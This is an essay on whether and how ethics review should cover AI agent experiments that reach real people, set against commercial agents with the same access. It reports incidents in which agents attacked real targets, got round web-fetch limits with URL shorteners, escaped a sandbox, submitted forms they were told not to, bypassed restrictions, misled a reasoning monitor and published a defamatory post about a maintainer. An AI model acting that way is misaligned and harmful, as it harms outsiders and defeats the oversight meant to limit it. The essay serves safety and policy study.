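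Reviewers shouldn't treat an instruction to the agent as a limit on where it can go. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in later experiments AISI, like Anthropic, found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person didn't reduce its attacks. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked authorisation, but a reviewer may not know in advance whether an agent will behave like Opus 4.7 or like Mythos 5. Technical limits can fail too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used URL shorteners to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Somebody therefore has to watch the run even when the limits look sound.

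Checking that tasks are solvable does find faults. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scoring loopholes, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Human judgment didn't always improve on the automated checks, because reviewers sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in use.

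Diario TI also argues that the team measuring a model's maximum ability shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a connection stays open. That team may lose its data if a run is stopped. If the plan already says that the run ends when the agent contacts an unlisted address, the person on duty doesn't have to weigh the data against a stranger's interests during the run.

This approach works less well for experiments like the AI Village, where choosing whom to write to is part of what the agents do. The organisers can't list the destinations without changing the experiment. A reviewer would have to either require a person to approve each message or accept a risk that nobody can describe. She could reasonably refuse to accept that risk if the team could learn the same thing from volunteers.

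### Six questions, seven cases

The table estimates whether honest answers to the six questions would have led a reviewer to stop or change each plan.

| Case in 2026 | Most relevant answer | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | The agents needed the internet only to download tools | Probably |
| Trajectory Labs' first event | The task was impossible, and Epoch hadn't agreed to the test | Probably |
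| Real government form submitted instead of a practice copy | Only the copy was supposed to receive the form | Probably |
| Philadelphia police tip | The agent would visit random pages, with no rule about forms | Cannot tell |
| German wiki | The agents could apparently read but not write | Probably not |
| Irregular's tests of Claude and Gemini | The agents would have no internet access | Probably not, unless someone tested the connection |
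| Hugging Face breach | Staff could stop the run if they saw odd traffic | Cannot tell |

A reviewer of the Philadelphia test might have asked about forms, but she might also have accepted an ineffective written instruction as a safeguard. In another case Search Engine Journal describes, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

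OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through an unknown software flaw, so a reviewer couldn't have found it in the plan. A reviewer could have required a strict rule for stopping the run. If engineers had followed it, the test might have ended in June, when they noticed unusual traffic. A reviewer could also have asked for a check that Anthropic now expects of outside evaluators, in which the model tries to escape before the real test, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. That check might or might not have exposed the flaw.

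Hindsight makes review look better than it would have at the time. The question about solvable tasks comes partly from these incidents. AISI describes open internet access with the filters off as common practice, so a reviewer from the same field might have seen nothing unusual in its plan. The table includes only experiments that went wrong, but the six questions would also have delayed an unknown number of harmless ones.

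### Reviewing the experiment again

Oversight of clinical research continues after a study is approved. Under the Common Rule, boards generally review riskier studies again at least once a year. Researchers must get the board's approval before changing an approved study, unless a subject is in immediate danger. They must also promptly report "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". This duty covers risks to bystanders, which the conditions for approving a study mostly leave out. Drug trials have further rules for reporting adverse events, which are medical problems that arise during the trial. A board can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

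A yearly check would be little use for an agent experiment that lasts a weekend. Reviewing amendments is more useful, especially if a change of model counts as one. Anthropic replayed the attack on the GitHub project from the same point in the transcript with different models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%. In a simulated version of the PyPI episode, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Changing the model alone can therefore change the risk greatly, and newer models aren't always more dangerous.

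An amendment rule would have required AISI to revisit its earlier judgment about internet access when it added Mythos 5 to the test. Full review of every new model would be impractical, since AISI compared seven in a single exercise. But the Common Rule lets one experienced reviewer approve minor changes, and an agent team could use a similar procedure. The team would run the experiment many times in a sandbox with the new model, compare the results with the old model's, and send them to one reviewer. The full committee would review the change only if the new model behaved worse.

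Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a rehearsal as important evidence even if the model states in its reasoning that the environment is simulated. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

Reports of harm to outsiders would help only if researchers looked for it promptly, which Anthropic didn't do with the false police tip.

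### What ethics review costs and prevents

Review takes time, and boards at different institutions can reach different decisions about the same plan. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, explain that many researchers strongly support review but object to burdens that don't add to participants' protection. Delay could be a particular problem for research on agents, because a team that waited two months for approval might be left studying an outdated model. By September, Anthropic was already testing a successor to the Mythos 5 model that AISI had used in July.

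There is much less evidence about how much harm review prevents. The University of Pennsylvania notes that researchers have studied the burdens of review well but its benefits very little, partly because it is hard to tell whether a board prevented a harm. Abbott and Grady found 43 empirical studies of US boards, on subjects such as structure, process and variation. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* argues that research on staffing, review times or consistency won't show whether boards work unless it also measures participants' welfare and rights. It suggests randomised trials.

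*Institutional Review Boards*, a 2023 report by GAO, which audits US agencies for Congress, recommended that federal officials examine and adopt ways to measure the boards' effectiveness. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed, and its advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), approved its own recommendation on the subject that October.

This gap in the evidence makes it hard to justify sending every agent experiment to a committee, though it doesn't show that review fails. Agent experiments may be easier to study than medical ones, because the logs record what the agent tried to do. A university could randomly assign lower-risk experiments to self-certification or a short review, then compare how often agents tried to exceed their limits. It would have to count blocked attempts, since serious harms are too rare to compare. At the rate Anthropic found in July, one bad run in about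 23,500, a trial might need tens of thousands of runs to record a single case.

### Monitoring, liability, insurance and incident reports

Real-time monitoring can stop an improvised action before it does harm. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its newer protections on the cases it disclosed in October, the protections blocked every one, but its engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

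A monitor still needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, and someone outside the team should check that scope before the run. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. A good monitor and a signed form could replace a committee for experiments that can cause only mild harm, but they shouldn't when one message the monitor misses could send the police to someone's home.

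Liability mostly applies after the harm, and only if the victim knows whom to sue and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The maintainer who rejected the AISI agent's code lost some time, but few people would sue over that. The threat of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful, and a team that ignored a reviewer's conditions might find it harder to argue in court that it took reasonable care. Liability therefore complements review, but it does little about small harms to many people.

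Compulsory insurance comes closer to replacing a board. An insurer might ask the same six questions before selling a policy, which would amount to prior review by a company that loses money if it gets the answers wrong. But insurers would struggle to set a price, because nobody counts the experiments that end without incident. They would also have little reason to prevent harms that don't lead to claims, such as wasted hours of a volunteer's time.

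Incident reports can't protect the first victim, but they have already helped later ones. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified its first three incidents, so it could alert organisations that hadn't noticed the intrusions.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without delay, but that duty wouldn't apply to a university team that only uses such a model. Outside investigation of AI companies is still largely voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate. Anthropic has promised its first "embedded evaluator", the consultancy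 Accenture, access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group.

A mandatory reporting system could cover anyone who gives an agent live access, including universities, and send the reports to review boards as well as regulators. If each report also included the number of similar runs that caused no trouble, reviewers could learn which of their questions were worth asking.

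## Is it fair to review research agents while commercial agents with the same access are not reviewed?

Universities and conferences can require review only from people they have some authority over, mostly researchers. Meanwhile, companies sell agents that can email, phone and pay strangers, and customers don't need a committee's approval to use them.

Suppose the restaurant team builds its agent on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 and emails 200 restaurants to ask whether they can cook safely for a guest with a nut allergy. A wedding planner asks Claude Duet, an Anthropic assistant that runs on the same model, to ask the same restaurants the same question. Each restaurant gets two nearly identical emails and spends a few minutes on each. If the university bases review on access, the team has to file its safeguards or wait for a committee before it can start, while the planner only has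 to approve the messages.

In the United States today, probably neither the research agent nor a commercial one would face an ethics review, because the team is studying its agent and not the restaurants. A rule that required review for real-world access only in research would create the difference, and it would hardly reduce the email restaurants receive. Meta's assistant Muse had millions of downloads within a month of its release, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. If a million people had such an assistant and one in a hundred used it to email a restaurant each week, restaurants would get 10,000 of these emails a week, 50 times as many as the study sends in total.

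### What commercial agents can do, and who checks them

Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user. Meta planned to release it in April 2026 but delayed it until September to make it more secure. A Meta vice president then said the work had let Muse "cross the threshold" of the company's minimum requirements. In the week of the launch, employees testing Muse reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*). One agent had bypassed its restrictions and exposed someone's private photos. Meta set the requirements and decided that Muse had met them, whereas an outside reviewer might have asked for another delay.

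OpenAI's dots, which came out later in September, arrange travel, schedule meetings and write software. Since November, Google's Gemini has been able to phone businesses and pay with Google Pay for users in the United States (Giret, 2026, *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf*).

Claude Duet, which Anthropic announced in October, has its own web browser and can make purchases with a virtual card. It is supposed to ask the user before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* adds that it is not allowed to trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user agrees. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet shows users exactly what it is about to do before it writes to anyone.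 The restaurant team's own agent would have no approval step unless the team built one, so the two emails could come from set-ups with quite different safeguards.

OpenClaw, the open-source program behind the App Store experiment and *Agents of Chaos*, gives its users more freedom. Whoever installs the program decides what to connect it to. It can send messages through WhatsApp, Slack and Signal, operate a browser and remember earlier sessions, and users can add abilities written by other people. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that these additions can change how an agent reasons and what it has permission to do.

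*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of outside checks. It covers 30 widely used agents that were on the market at the end of 2025, before Muse, dots and Duet. It found documented third-party testing for only three of them: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. It found no information about such testing for 23 agents, and no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it. This omission is serious because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and memory.

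These figures cover only what companies publish, so some companies may have commissioned tests without announcing them. Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four developers sent substantive comments. A documented test counts as prior review only if the tester can delay the release. Apple can delay apps in its store, but its staff approved Kapoor and colleagues' breathing app with a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's review may not reveal much about how an assistant treats strangers.

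### The matplotlib attack

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recounts. The post claimed that Shambaugh had rejected the code only because AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

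Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the work for volunteers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had also set this task aside for beginners and spent longer writing it up than changing the code himself would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, regardless of who wrote it.

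About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations attributed to him, and later admitted that an AI tool had made them up. Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down some code, now had two sets of false or hostile claims about him online, one from the agent and one from the news site.

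The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. He called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises his account. He ran an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts and a schedule for finding projects and submitting code. He switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

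The agent's operator said he had not asked for the post or read it before the agent published it. His messages to the agent were mostly a few words long, such as "Respond how you want". He said that when the agent told him about the negative reaction, he told it to act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh, but had left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A reviewer might have approved the file too, but could still have asked why nobody would read the agent's posts before they went online.

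Nobody has independently confirmed the operator's story. 404 Media cautions that people exaggerate what such agents do on their own, and that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from humans. Shambaugh believes the operator didn't plan the post but thinks the damage would be the same either way. The operator's intent matters for review, because a committee can ask a careless operator for better safeguards but can do little about one who wants to attack somebody and hides it.

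### When does using an agent become research?

MJ Rathbun's operator said he had thought of the project as a social experiment "internally". He had a question, but The Decoder's report of his account mentions no method for answering it and no plan to publish, so the project probably wouldn't count as research under the Common Rule. Shambaugh suspects the operator kept the agent running because the public reaction had made him curious, which would mean the project became more of an experiment after the harm.

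A doctoral student could have run the same agent with the same personality file and counted how many projects accepted its code. That would have been research, and a university that reviewed agents with live access would have examined the plan. The student's intention to write a paper would not have changed how the agent affected Shambaugh.

Companies also blur the boundary between research and commercial use. Anthropic calls Duet a "research preview", but its users have real businesses and its messages may reach real suppliers. Meta's employees were still testing Muse when the public started using it. Andon Labs's shop, where the agent Luna hires staff and serves customers, is both a business and an experiment. If review depended on the word "research", an organisation could avoid it by calling the same activity a product, a pilot or a hobby.

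An agent's access is easier to establish. The agent MJ Rathbun could publish anything about anyone, and nobody checked its posts first. On the three scales for reversibility, reach and effect, that access would require full review whether the operator was a student, a company or an anonymous enthusiast, although an enthusiast has no committee to apply to.

### The older argument about research exceptionalism

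Philosophers argued about why research faces stricter rules than similar activities long before anyone ran AI agents. A scientist may need a committee's approval to interview people, while a journalist can ask them the same questions without it. Critics call this research exceptionalism. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called it a boundary problem, because the difference has to be justified.

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, points out that the boundary also divides research from research. A university may need approval for an experiment that a company can run freely. He examines four possible reasons for this and finds that three of them fail:

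- Company research isn't always safer. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian.
- Companies and universities test technology in the same streets, homes and websites.
- Both may want to make money, solve a social problem or satisfy their curiosity.

Mollen is less certain about the fourth argument, that scientists have special professional duties. They may owe the public more because it pays for their work, or because science depends on its trust. He replies that companies also need the public's trust and test their products on public roads, but he admits that this reply is inconclusive.

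He compares two kinds of research. That comparison supports holding OpenAI's tests or the trials by Meta's employees to the standards of a university experiment, but it doesn't establish that the wedding planner's use of Duet should face review, since she isn't testing anything.

People may also dislike experiments for reasons that have little to do with risk. In 2019 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and her colleagues published studies in which participants judged short descriptions of a decision. In one, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a set of safety steps. Some participants read that every doctor would wear a badge listing the steps, and others that every treatment room would have a poster listing them. Another group read that the director would randomly assign patients to one arrangement or the other and compare the results. Participants often thought the experiment was less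 appropriate than imposing either measure on everyone, even though every patient in the experiment would get one of those two measures.

Restaurant owners might similarly resent the team's email more than the planner's, even if both take the same amount of their time. A board shouldn't mistake that resentment for extra risk. But Meyer's finding concerns experiments whose parts people already accept. It doesn't justify dismissing objections to an agent that poses as a trauma counsellor, because people would object to that outside an experiment too.

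### What happens if only researchers face review

The most obvious problem is that the rule would restrict a study without protecting the people the study contacts, as with the restaurants. Burnett and Feamster made much the same argument in defense of Encore. Narayanan and Zevenbergen's warning about a race to the bottom also applies here.

Review could also push experiments to places where nobody reviews them. Mollen calls this regulatory arbitrage and illustrates it with a study by Facebook and researchers at Cornell University. Without telling users, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts some of them saw, to find out whether their own posts would become more positive or negative. Cornell's review board decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data before the university's researchers became involved. Mollen points out that others could deliberately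 avoid review the same way, though he doesn't accuse Facebook or the researchers of doing so.

A university team could avoid review by asking a company to run its agent and then analysing the logs. The university could prevent this by applying its rule to anyone who helps to design the experiment, even if someone else runs the agent. The rule would be harder to enforce against a student who runs OpenClaw at home and describes the results on a blog instead of in a paper. Nobody knows how many researchers would do either.

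Reviewing only research agents could also weaken independent scrutiny. The gaps that Staufer and colleagues found mean that outsiders know little about how most agents behave. A university team studying whether Muse tells shopkeepers the truth would have to wait for approval while Meta went on selling the product. Meanwhile, the public would depend on Meta's statements, leaked internal posts and complaints from shopkeepers. Self-certification would avoid most of the delay, so this objection is much stronger against committee review.

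### What researchers do differently

Experiments can be riskier than ordinary use of the same model. AISI switched off the hacking filters, Trajectory Labs set an impossible task, and Shapira and colleagues asked their recruits to make agents misbehave. Researchers may need such conditions to find faults before customers do, but they are trying to produce failures that a company selling an assistant normally wants to prevent.

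Customers and researchers also have different interests in the exchange. The wedding planner needs a correct answer from the restaurant and may bring it 80 guests. If Duet insults the owner, the planner could lose the booking. The research team doesn't have that risk, and the restaurant gets nothing for its trouble unless the team pays it. Researchers therefore have a reason to take more care with strangers than a customer would.

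It is a weaker reason for trusting companies. The restaurant is a customer of neither Meta nor the university, and Meta may never hear that Muse misled it. Amazon blocked Muse from its store, but a small restaurant can't easily keep an assistant out of its inbox. The matplotlib agent had an everyday task and no special instructions to misbehave.

Companies and a government institute also ran most of the tests that harmed outsiders in 2026. Missing safeguards and extreme tasks are therefore good reasons to review a test, whoever runs it. Neither reason applies to a university study that uses a commercial assistant, with its safeguards on, for a task that customers give it every day.

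### Applying the rule to whoever grants the access

Mollen observes that tightening one set of rules or relaxing the other can remove an inconsistency between them. He prefers to tighten the rules for companies. Basing the review requirement on an agent's access could do this if the requirement applied to whoever decides what the agent may do in the world.

No committee could review every message that millions of customers send, but a reviewer could examine Meta's single decision, for all of them, about whether Muse may email people without asking its user. She could do this before the release, using the same questions about limits, monitoring and stopping that she would ask a university. According to Mollen, regulation differs from a company's own ethics process because outsiders impose it, it is mandatory and it can stop the work. Meta's internal threshold delayed Muse for months, but Meta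 imposed it on itself and could have lowered it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a company sells tools for building agents. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's product, which lets businesses set up agents that act automatically when a customer record changes. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. A review of the product could cover its default settings, but someone would still have to check each business's changes.

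OpenClaw's users would be even harder to reach. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, and he switched between models, so a check by any one model company would have failed. A legal duty on operators wouldn't ensure that agents were reviewed before they ran, but it might deter some operators and would let victims pursue any they could find.

Companies also couldn't adopt the universities' rules unchanged. Mollen (2025) argues in *Prototype Ethics* that tests on public streets or websites often can't preserve informed consent and the right to withdraw without severe changes to the tests. A release review for Muse would therefore have to focus on what the agent can do to people who never agreed to deal with it.

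### Exempting what customers already do

Until companies face such a review, a university could at least stop asking more of its researchers than the risk warrants. It could exempt an experiment from review if:

- the agent is a released product with its usual safeguards on
- customers commonly give it the same kind of task
- no recipient gets more messages than an ordinary customer would send
- the set-up doesn't allow the agent to cause serious harm

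The restaurant team would qualify if it used Duet and approved each message, as the planner does. AISI's test would fail the first condition, and Trajectory's would fail the second because it uses made-up problems, which few customers ask to have answered.

The last condition keeps the exemption from expanding as products become more dangerous. Without it, a researcher could argue that running MJ Rathbun was an ordinary use of OpenClaw, and might well be right. The exemption would also give researchers a reason to leave safeguards on when their question doesn't require turning them off.

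### Protecting researchers who accept review

Researchers might object less to review if they got something in return. Those who test commercial agents risk breaking the developer's terms of service, and the developer can then close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same research from account closures.

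The second would have been useful to the *Agent Meltdowns* team, because OpenAI's systems blocked its agent's account. The proposal's most important condition is that a company shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had at the time. Prior review could help meet that condition. If an independent reviewer had approved the plan and the researchers had followed it, the company would find it harder to claim that they had acted in bad faith.

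Such an agreement would bind only the AI company and the researchers, so the restaurants, Amazon and a maintainer like Shambaugh should keep every right to complain, block the agent or sue. A reviewer's approval can be evidence that a team took care, but it can't waive the claim of someone the agent has defamed.
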